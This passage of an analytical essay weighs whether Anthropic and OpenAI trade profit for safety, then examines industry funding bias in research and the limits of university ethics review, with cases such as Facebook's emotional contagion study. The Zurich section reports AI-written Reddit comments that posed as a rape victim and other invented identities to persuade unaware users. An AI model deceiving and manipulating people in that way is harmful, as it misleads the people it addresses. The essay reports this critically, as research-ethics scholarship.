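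Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. In Gan's scenario, which borrows its starting numbers from Lifland's organisation, the common rule adds 51 months, and six weeks is less than 3% of that. A delay can therefore be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to make the world safer.

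Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that they had fallen below the $83 sale price the week before and reached $98.85 after the news. If investors reward caution, even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to be cautious, so the rise makes the delay weaker evidence that the company was sacrificing profit for safety.

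But one morning's share price is poor evidence of what investors thought about safety. An Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned a training delay to Mills the week before. There were also rumours that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which investors may have taken as a sign of its technical lead. Nolan notes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours and that some experts dismissed some of the claims as probably overblown. Anthropic's leaders couldn't have counted on the share price rising when they chose to delay.

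The essay also shows that Anthropic will accept a much longer wait if its competitors must accept it too. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. As with a joint slowdown, a sincere company and a selfish one would both ask less of themselves than of the whole industry, though a selfish one might have chosen not to wait at all.

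### Sorting the decisions

The first group of decisions gave up revenue or speed for safety. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that both companies partly restricted access to some models because of their hacking abilities, and that OpenAI planned to limit access to GPT-5.6 amid concerns at the White House. In October, The News International reported that OpenAI had paused training, while Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) described a delayed release. The two reports imply different sacrifices, because a delayed release mainly reduces sales, whereas a pause in training slows progress.

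| Decision | How it could serve profit | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | It may attract staff and customers who share the objection | Sincere belief |
| Both companies restricted access to some models | It avoids blame and lawsuits over cyberattacks | Sincere belief; government pressure on OpenAI |
| Anthropic delayed training | It protects a valuable model from theft and strengthens a reputation for care | Sincere belief; preparation for rules it expects |
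| OpenAI delayed a release or paused training | It limits further damage to its reputation after the Hugging Face break-in | Sincere belief; expected regulation |

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence against Armstrong's prediction that profit will win "every time." The company lost money immediately, while any gain in reputation was uncertain and would come later. The prediction holds only if Anthropic's leaders reasonably expected to earn the money back. They might have, given how much the company relies on its reputation to recruit, but anyone who argues this should be able to estimate how many recruits or customers the refusal was worth.

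The restricted releases are much weaker evidence. A company whose model helped criminals break into a bank would face lawsuits, angry customers and possibly new laws, so it has good selfish reasons to be careful. The training delay lies somewhere in between. Better security against theft protects the company's most valuable property, and Anthropic would want it even if the model were harmless. Alignment work may also improve the product. Profit explains why Anthropic would do both, but it explains less well why the company would stop training in the meantime.

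The second group consists of decisions that weakened a commitment or may have done so.

| Decision | How it could serve profit | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dissolved the team promised a fifth of its computing power | It frees computing power for products | Reorganisation; a changed view of the research |
| OpenAI closed another team in February 2026 | It saves money and management time | Reorganisation |
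| Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy | It helps the company keep up with rivals | A belief that stopping alone would achieve little |

Law and reputation explain these decisions poorly, since no law requires a company to close a safety team and breaking a public promise usually brings bad press. That leaves profit, sincere belief and ordinary management. Profit is a strong candidate for the dissolved team because the promise involved a resource that the rest of the company badly wanted. For Anthropic's policy, profit and belief lead to the same decision, since someone who thinks a careful company should stay in the lead will not want it to stop alone. The three dismissals shouldn't be grouped with either case unless evidence emerges about what the researchers shared.

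Both groups are also incomplete, since companies announce their sacrifices but have little reason to publicise safeguards they decided against. The number of decisions in each group would therefore depend as much on who disclosed them as on how the companies behave.

Anthropic's choice in January should be more informative than most of these cases because the company has said in advance what the delay is for. Suppose a competitor releases a much better model in December. If Anthropic then resumes training on schedule without showing that its security and alignment have improved, the most likely reason will be profit or fear of falling behind. If it extends the delay while losing customers to the competitor, profit will be a poor explanation. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check whether the improvements are real.

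## Company money in university research

Unlike scientists at Google and Meta, university researchers don't need a company's approval to publish, so they are an obvious check on what companies say about their own products. But many take company grants, write papers with company staff or depend on company data. Medicine has had the same problem for much longer, so the best measurements of how a sponsor's money affects research come from drug trials.

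### The funding effect in drug trials

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to reach results that favour the sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found this, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

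Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference to those findings.

Company trials did as well as others on most of the usual checks, and better on blinding (keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets the drug), so sloppy methods don't seem to be the cause. But a trial can pass those checks and still compare the drug with a weak alternative. A more innocent possibility is that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. However, Cochrane also found that the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched the studies' own results less often than in other research (0.83 times as often), which choosing promising drugs wouldn't explain. Only six papers looked at this, so the evidence is tentative.

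More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials funded at least partly by companies. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high, probably in part because doctors cite successful trials more than failed ones.

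### Selective funding

A sponsor can shift a whole field's findings without changing anyone's results. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a social network harms its users, and each publishes one paper a year. Half of them ask people to take a short break from the network, and 20% of these studies find harm. The other half follow people for years, and 60% of those studies find harm. In total, 40 of the 100 papers report harm.

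Now the network's owner gives grants to the first half without interfering in their work. With the extra money, each publishes three papers a year. Of the 200 papers now published, 60 report harm, so the share has fallen from 40% to 30% even though nobody has lied, changed a method or taken an instruction.

Selective funding means supporting researchers whose topics or methods already suit the funder. In their 2025 paper on tech research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from heart medicine. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. The money helped those scientists publish and advance in the profession, which gave them more say over which methods others used.

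A company can also fund good research on other causes of a harm its products contribute to. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Lack of exercise matters, but a reader who sees many studies of it and few of sugar will get a distorted idea of what makes people fat. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies do something similar when they fund research on how users can be "nudged" to share less misinformation, because this research draws attention to users and away from platform design.

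Peer review and disclosure are poor protection against company money skewing which studies get done. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, and each paper may be sound. Readers can learn from a disclosure who paid for that paper, but not which studies other researchers couldn't afford to do.

### The comparison with tobacco

Tobacco companies were deliberately selective in the research they funded. By 1986 their research council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers, who usually made the decisions, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and sought out research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

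Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, use this history to look for similar behaviour by large technology companies. They identify four aims behind the tobacco money:

- to make the industry look socially responsible
- to influence events and decisions at the universities it funded
- to influence what individual scientists chose to study
- to find sympathetic academics who could be useful to it, for example as witnesses against new laws

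"The Grey Hoodie Project" finds a parallel in technology for each of the tobacco industry's four aims in funding universities, though some parallels are much closer than others. A former employee of Google's policy and public relations department described deliberately using a professor to influence policy, which closely matches the fourth aim, finding receptive academics who could be useful to the industry. The parallel for the second aim, influencing events and decisions at funded universities, is looser. Google sponsored all three of the early meetings of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, but sponsorship alone doesn't show that Google changed what anyone said there.

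Google itself has argued that a sponsor's interests can taint research. When a campaign group criticised Google's funding of academics in 2017, the company questioned the group's work because Oracle, a competitor, had paid for it.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company money skews research whether or not anyone means it to. They don't accuse technology companies of trying to influence universities, because "we cannot prove this claim". We know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced them to hand over their records. Lawsuits against Meta have also revealed many internal documents, but the best-known ones concern the company's own research rather than its grants.

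Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of those with known funding sources, 52% had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Many professors published too little about their funding to be classified, so the true share could be much lower or higher. The last two columns below show the share if none, or all, of the unclassified professors had received such money.

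| Professors | Funded, among those with known sources | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 in computer science | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| The 135 who work on AI | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| The 49 with a paper on AI ethics | 58% | 39% | 71% |

Companies don't seem to have singled out the ethicists, since they funded the same share of AI professors in general. If they had been trying to win over likely critics, they would probably have funded a larger share of the ethicists.

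If past jobs, internships and student fellowships are also counted, the share with some financial link rises to 84% of all the professors with known sources and 97% of those who had written on ethics. Critics tend to remember these figures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), for instance, cites the study as showing that the "large majority" of academic computer scientists have had such links. But the study establishes such links for only 47% of the full sample of 267, which includes the unclassified professors. The whole sample also comes from elite universities that attract more company money than most. The study counts a ten-year-old internship the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla think even old links matter because time spent in a company makes its view of ethics seem normal, but they didn't test this.

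They also acknowledge that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and showing that an algorithm has damaged society is much harder than showing that smoking has killed someone. They chose the comparison partly because it provokes a strong reaction. Early readers had insisted that peer review would protect computer science, but they took conflicts of interest more seriously once they thought about cigarettes.

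### Undisclosed ties in social media research

In a later study of far more researchers, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for any year in which an author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from one of them, or written a paper with its employees. They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if this had happened within the period its journal's rules cover, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

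By this definition 49% of the papers had ties, but only 20% showed any link to the companies, even counting authors' job titles and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42% had ties.

Most of these authors probably weren't hiding anything. The most common tie was co-writing a paper with a company employee, which many academics wouldn't consider a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) even found authors who thanked a company for funding and declared no competing interests in the same article. But misunderstanding about co-authorship can't fully explain the omissions, because authors failed to disclose funding at about the same rate as collaboration.

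The true number of ties is probably higher. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Half the papers had company ties although only 21% of the authors did, partly because a paper needs only one tied author and partly because the same people appear on many papers. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support, and authors with six or more papers in the collection almost always had a tie. Companies may seek out prominent scientists, or a company's data may help a scientist become prominent, but the study can't establish which.

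Of the 80 academic editors the researchers identified, 34% had ties, a higher share than among authors. The 80 editors had handled 167 of the papers, and those with ties had handled 35% of these. None of the published papers disclosed the editors' ties. In 11% of the cases where an editor had ties, the editor had also recently co-authored work with one of the paper's authors, which is a lapse in ordinary editorial standards regardless of company ties. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

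The study also sorted the papers into five topics by the sources they cited. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Research on sharing often tests what makes people share false headlines, while research on platform dynamics is more likely to reveal problems with the platform itself. Selective funding by a company worried about its product would produce this pattern.

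Another explanation is possible. Research on platform dynamics relies heavily on the study of networks, while experiments with headlines suit psychologists. Network researchers and psychologists may differ in how often they work with companies for reasons unrelated to what they might find. Lack of data is a less likely explanation, because researchers with inside access should find it easier to study how a platform works, yet they did less of it.

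The mental health results fit the profit explanation badly. Papers on mental health had about the usual share of industry ties, even though Meta later agreed to pay states billions of dollars over the subject. If companies had steered academics away from the topics most expensive to them, we would expect fewer ties there too. The study compared topics and not conclusions, so companies might still have favoured researchers who found little harm.

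### How the estimate of one in five works

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that no more than about one in five of these papers was independent of industry from writing to review. Of the 295 papers, 194 had a known tie to industry through an author or editor, leaving 101 with no known tie of that kind. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but of the 82 who were named, across 49 papers, about 30% had ties.

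If each of the remaining 101 papers had two reviewers, each with a 30% chance of a tie, about 49% of those papers (70% of 70%) would have no ties. That is about 50 papers, or 17% of all 295. The researchers' statistical model gives 20%, with a range of about 15% to 26%.

The 82 named reviewers had agreed to be identified, and people who agree to this may differ from those who don't. If only 15% of reviewers had ties, the same calculation would leave 25% of the papers independent. If none had ties, 34% would be independent, so ties reach about two-thirds of the papers even without the reviewers. Including the data on named reviewers only lowers the independent share from one in three to one in five.

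The larger problem is how strictly the estimate defines "independent". Someone who reviewed a paper about X would count as having a link to industry if they had written an article with a Microsoft employee four years earlier, even though they may have had no reason to favour anybody. The estimate is good evidence of how widespread ties are, but it doesn't measure how many papers the companies influenced.

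The researchers also declare industry ties, including a research centre that has received Microsoft money and one member's role on a Meta grant in 2018. They haven't released their data because it would identify individuals, so others can't easily check how they classified each author.

### The nearest equivalents for AI

All these figures are about social media research. There seems to be no comparable study of AI safety research, but several studies have measured company involvement in AI research as a whole.

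*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged money from governments or nonprofits. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with public or nonprofit money and 10 for those with no declared funding. They also drew on a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their references going to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other two groups.

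The "insularity" in the title also applies to papers without company funding. Company-funded papers cite one another more than one would expect, but publicly funded papers and papers with no declared funding each cite their own group even more. AI researchers seem to have a general habit of citing people with similar funding.

Shared authorship is more common than acknowledged funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that 28% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author from a company, and that the share was more than a third in 2024. Fewer than 3% of the papers came from companies alone, so most of the papers with company authors were collaborations with academics. The field's main organisation didn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, though many of them had to when they published in journals.

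In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 papers from three large conferences and found only three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Between 15% and 20% of the papers with only university authors mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. But company papers referred to social impact about as often as academic ones, which one wouldn't expect if company involvement made researchers avoid the subject.

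University researchers may depend on companies even if they never take a grant from one. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used a model already trained by someone else, nearly always a company. They also cite an estimate that companies' share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. According to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, companies also increasingly dominate the supply of data, skilled researchers and computing power. Aitken and colleagues stress that their work is "not proof of industry capture", since researchers can rely on a company's model without serving the company's interests.

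Undisclosed company ties do occur in writing about AI risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that five of an AI policy article's seventeen authors had company positions that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The omission is serious because the article was about how to regulate their industry, but this is a single case that critics picked out.

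None of these studies can show whether company money changes what academics find about AI risk. Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, but they didn't compare university researchers who had company money with those who didn't. Most of the broader counts also end by 2024, and several end by 2022, before chatbots became a large business.

### What the money and data make possible

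Giving up company money would have drawbacks too. Aitken and colleagues cite research in which academics with industry funding published more and said the money let them study newer and more interesting questions. Companies also have data that nobody else can collect, and their staff can put a good idea into a product that millions of people use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the harshest critics of industry influence, don't want to end collaboration with companies.

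The terms of access can matter more than the money. For a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics help design experiments on its platforms that they could not have run alone. But Meta had to approve every design, and the study's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, and the researchers had not disclosed these measures when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution.

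Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing project with Meta, kept researchers waiting almost two years for data. After several papers had come out, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Nobody has shown that this was deliberate, but outsiders could not check the data.

A newer project gives four teams data about teenagers on Meta's platform, but the teams can't ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research suggests that they would need this information, because it found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Without it, an outside team could do honest, careful work and still miss the harm.

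A sound result can go out of date when the company changes its product. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the US in April 2025. The researchers admitted that the measure they had tested was no longer possible there and that users might now see many more falsehoods. A company could still quote the reassuring finding without mentioning these caveats.

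Researchers who refuse a company's terms may be unable to do their study. X told some academics to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Public funding would cover salaries and computers, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to see what a platform shows its users.

### Money without a profit motive

Charitable money has also shaped AI safety research. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a community formed around preventing AI catastrophe. The community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The study traces how the community spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

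In 2022, a fund linked to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to these causes. Many of its grants strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund closed later that year when his company went bankrupt, but the community continued.

This looks a lot like selective funding. A donor who fears extinction will naturally support people who study it, and those people will then publish more, advise students and judge the next competition. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same study to warn of a "monoculture", in which a small, close-knit group relies heavily on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field escaped some of academia's faults by building its own institutions outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

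Cost can narrow a field further, whoever funds it. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, a paper that needs only computers can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A charity with a fixed budget would have to give up hundreds of the cheaper papers to fund one such study. This may help explain why Silva found so few safety papers that studied people, though a charity that cared enough about the results could still fund that research.

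Charity and profit are not always separate. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reports close links between a UN panel on AI and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor with money in an AI company may sincerely fear AI and still prefer some remedies to others.

### Profit or dependence on any funder

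Drug trials offer the best way to separate the effect of company funding from the effect of depending on any funder. Most studies in Cochrane's comparison group also had funders, such as governments and charities, so dependence on a funder alone can't explain why company trials report more favourable results. The cause is particular to companies, either a stake in the product or a habit of testing promising drugs. If the gap between results and conclusions holds up, bias towards the product explains at least part of the difference between company trials and the others.

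Nobody has a similar figure for AI, and it would be a mistake to apply the 1.27 from drug trials. Drug trials test whether a product works, and enough of them are similar to allow comparison. Studies of AI risk address very different questions, and many don't test a funder's product at all. The bias could be smaller for that reason, or larger because AI researchers have fewer agreed methods to constrain them.

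Dependence on funders of any kind probably explains more of the choice of topics than profit does. Charities, which sell nothing, have concentrated attention on catastrophe, and universities neglect some of the same subjects as companies. In the social media papers, company ties visibly affected two of five topics. Profit is most plausible as an explanation when the neglected question could embarrass the funder, as with platform design, and much less plausible when the topic is only expensive or unfashionable.

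This evidence supports the weak claim about universities but not the strong one. Company money probably shifts which questions academics study, and it may tilt their conclusions when the funder's own product is at stake. But at the conferences Gnewuch and Ruas studied, about five times as many papers acknowledged public or nonprofit funding as company funding. Among the social media papers, company ties were about as common in research on mental health, which companies have reason to avoid, as in the whole collection.

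Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. The same comparison could be made before and after a researcher's first company grant, with researchers funded by a charity as a comparison group. If researchers change topics after either kind of grant, they are choosing topics to suit their funders, whether companies or charities. If they were already working on those topics, the funders are choosing researchers whose work already suits them. If only those with company grants become less critical of the funder's products, profit would be the most likely reason.

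## Ethics review at universities and what it leaves out

Companies can influence academic research through grants, data and jobs, but universities have their own checks on research involving people. In the US, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews the plan for such a study before it begins. The board can approve the plan, reject it or require changes, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. Federal rules mostly keep boards from considering how AI might affect society. A board that did so could raise risks that companies and their academic partners would rather not discuss.

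### What a review board may consider

University ethics boards trace back to the Belmont Report of 1979, a statement of research ethics that followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. In 1991, federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a set of regulations based on the report's principles. The boards check, for example, that participants know what they are agreeing to and that a study doesn't expose them to unnecessary risk.

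Much AI research never reaches an ethics review board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that the Common Rule covers research about people, so boards like the one at Stanford, where they work, consider studies of algorithms outside their remit.

Even when a study involves people, the rule limits what the board may weigh (45 CFR 46.111). The board compares the risks to participants with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. But it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

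Suppose a university team trains a language model to write persuasive political messages and tests it on 500 volunteers. The university's ethics board can ask whether the volunteers consented, whether the messages might upset them and who will see their answers. When the board weighs the study's benefits against its risks, it can count the importance of what the team learns but not the risk that a government will later use the method to manipulate millions of voters. If the team used software instead of volunteers to score the messages, it probably wouldn't need the board's approval.

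This rule explains much of why university ethics review leaves out AI's social risks. Profit isn't part of the explanation, because the rule is older than today's AI industry and boards apply it the same way whether a charity, a government or a company pays for the study. The rule doesn't explain why researchers themselves neglect a risk, since it doesn't stop them from studying one.

The clause, which bars review boards from considering a study's effects on policy, can even protect research from commercial pressure. Without it, a university that had received a large gift from a social media company could reject a study of teenagers' mental health by claiming that the findings might lead to harmful regulation.

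A federal advisory committee, SACHRP, has proposed a more modest change. Its *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* recommends that boards also try to reduce risks to non-participants whom the research could harm, and notes that many boards already consider such risks. This could protect the flatmates of someone who tests a recording device at home, but it would do little about harms that arise years later, when someone else uses the results.

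### The Facebook and Cornell experiment

The Common Rule applies to universities mainly because they take federal research money. A company that takes no such money and isn't seeking approval for a drug or medical device doesn't have to follow it, as Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explains. When a company and a university work together, it can be unclear whether the rule applies.

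The best-known case is an experiment on emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds, leaving out some posts with positive words for some users and some posts with negative words for others. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The paper describes the experiment as a test of "whether posts with emotional content are more engaging", a question of commercial interest to Facebook.

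Adam Kramer of Facebook wrote the paper with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the experiment. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann collected the conflicting accounts of who did what in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014).

| Step | According to the paper | According to Cornell |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the experiment | All three authors | Hancock and Guillory joined "initial discussions" |
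| Running it | Kramer | Facebook, independently |
| Holding the users' data | Facebook's software processed the posts, and no researcher saw the text | Hancock and Guillory had no access |
| Analysing | Kramer | Hancock and Guillory analysed the results |
| Writing the paper | All three authors | Hancock and Guillory, with Facebook staff |

Cornell's board decided that it didn't need to review the project. Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only results, so the board concluded that he wasn't directly engaged in research on people. *Experiments in Social Media* (Walsh, 2019) reports that Hancock consulted the board after the experiment was over, so a review would have come too late to protect anyone.

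The paper then went to *PNAS*, which required approval from the authors' review board and a statement that participants had given informed consent. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, later wrote that the authors had told her they had Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". She had chaired a review board for a decade and thought the journal shouldn't second-guess Cornell's. For consent, the authors relied on Facebook's data policy, which every user accepts when opening an account.

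A month after publication, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Verma added that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the rule didn't forbid the authors to use the company's data.

The journal relied on Cornell, Cornell relied on Facebook having done the experiment, and Facebook relied on its terms of use. Nobody outside the company had judged whether it was acceptable to try to make people sadder without telling them. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, warns of "IRB laundering", in which a university avoids review and informed consent by leaving enough of the work to an unregulated partner.

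There is no evidence that the authors divided the work this way to avoid the board, as the word "laundering" suggests. Facebook had the users and the software, so it would have run the experiment in any case. But the arrangement still let the experiment avoid the board's review. Cornell also benefited. Its press release had presented the work as a study by social scientists at Cornell, another university and Facebook, but after the outcry, Cornell stressed how little its researchers had done.

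### How journals treat company experiments

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that journals routinely waive ethics board approval for company research. Companies can therefore publish experiments that academics couldn't ethically run, and academics can't repeat those experiments to check the results. They cite four papers, including the emotional contagion study and a study of Twitter's algorithm that involved millions of users. They don't count how many company papers received a waiver, so they have good evidence that journals grant waivers but not that they do so routinely.

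One of their four examples is also wrong. In 2010, Facebook showed most of its adult US users a message encouraging them to vote in that day's midterm elections. Walsh obtained the application for the study from James Fowler of the University of California, San Diego, whose review board had approved it months before the election and waived consent. Fowler had argued that asking 61 million people for consent would be extremely expensive and might change how they behaved. He also called the risk minimal, because the main concern was a loss of confidentiality.

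Walsh objects that the experiment could have changed who won an election. The experiment produced an estimated 340,000 extra votes, and two seats in Vermont's House of Representatives were each decided by a single vote that day. Spread evenly over the country, 340,000 votes would mean four or five in a Vermont district of about 4,200 people. If Facebook's users there leaned towards one party, that could have been enough to change the result, but nobody can determine whether it did.

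The long-range clause probably didn't prevent the board from considering whether the experiment could change an election result, because that would have been a direct effect of the experiment and wouldn't have required anyone to apply its findings. The application didn't mention the possibility. Requiring approval from a university board therefore doesn't ensure that anyone considers the effects on society, even when a company's experiment goes through the normal process.

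Academics don't always seek approval either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that found only 13.9% of the papers using Reddit data mentioned a review board or anything similar. Most such research probably involves reading public posts, which is much less intrusive than changing what people see. Still, a lack of board approval doesn't necessarily indicate company influence.

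Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require independent approval for all research on people in this field, which they say could also help reveal how much company research goes unpublished. But according to a commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Facebook attracted criticism because it published its findings, while experiments meant only to increase its revenue receive less scrutiny. A stricter rule might therefore lead companies to publish less but experiment just as much. Journals have leverage mainly because company scientists want the prestige of publishing, so the rule would work best for companies that need to recruit these scientists.

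### The Zurich experiment on Reddit users

An experiment linked to the University of Zurich is a useful comparison because no company was behind it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience to make its argument more credible. For example, it posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

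The researchers also had an AI model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, to tailor the replies to them. None of the users knew about the study, but the researchers told the model in its instructions that the users "have provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

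Unlike Cornell's board, Zurich's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. In April 2024 it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice wasn't legally binding, so the researchers were able to break the forum's ban on AI comments anyway.

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the study only afterwards, so the researchers are responsible. This seems inconsistent with the formal warning that, according to the forum's moderators, the university gave the principal investigator. Zurich and Cornell each distanced itself from a study that had embarrassed it, which a university would want to do whether or not a company was involved.

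The researchers defended the study by arguing that it is important for society to know how well AI can persuade people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first defended it too, in a reply that the moderators published. The university called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), however, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that researchers have to inform participants even of small risks. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews.

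OpenAI has a much larger financial interest in persuasive AI, but it had studied the same question less intrusively. The moderators noted that OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and didn't experiment on members without their consent. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to behave well, because it has an agreement with Reddit to train its models on the site's content. In this case, at least, a company protecting a business relationship treated the forum's members better than academics whose ethics committee could only give advice.

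### Has commercial pressure changed a board's decision?

Nobody seems to have shown that commercial pressure changed a university review board's decision about research on AI or social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who look hard for industry influence, describe no such case. Cornell based its decision on who had run the experiment, and there is no sign that Facebook tried to influence it. Commercial interest plays a part earlier, when a company decides to experiment on its users, and later, when a journal accepts the results without an ethics review.

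Researchers could test for such pressure directly by sending several hundred board members the same study plan, such as a test of a companion chatbot on teenagers. Half would read that a government agency was funding the study, and half that an AI company was, and that the company had also promised their university a new building. If the second group approved the plan more often or asked for fewer changes, the difference would have to come from the sponsor. The experiment on forensic experts used the same method.

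Board members might be more careful in an experiment than at work, so researchers would also need records of real decisions. They could look at how a board treated company-linked projects before and after its university received a large company gift, and compare this with decisions at similar universities that received no gift. The comparison should include projects that the board decided not to review, since it would otherwise miss the Facebook study. It should also match projects by who collects the data, because a board may have good reason to exempt a project in which academics receive only anonymous results, and companies are often the ones who can supply such results.

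Even this design would miss a project that researchers had arranged from the start to need no board review. Interviews about how and why collaborators divided the work could reveal some of these cases.

### Attempts to widen review

Research funders have long asked applicants how their work would affect society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders' criteria emphasise public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention possible harm. In one experiment, a British funder required nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their projects, and most listed relatively minor ones, such as laboratory safety.

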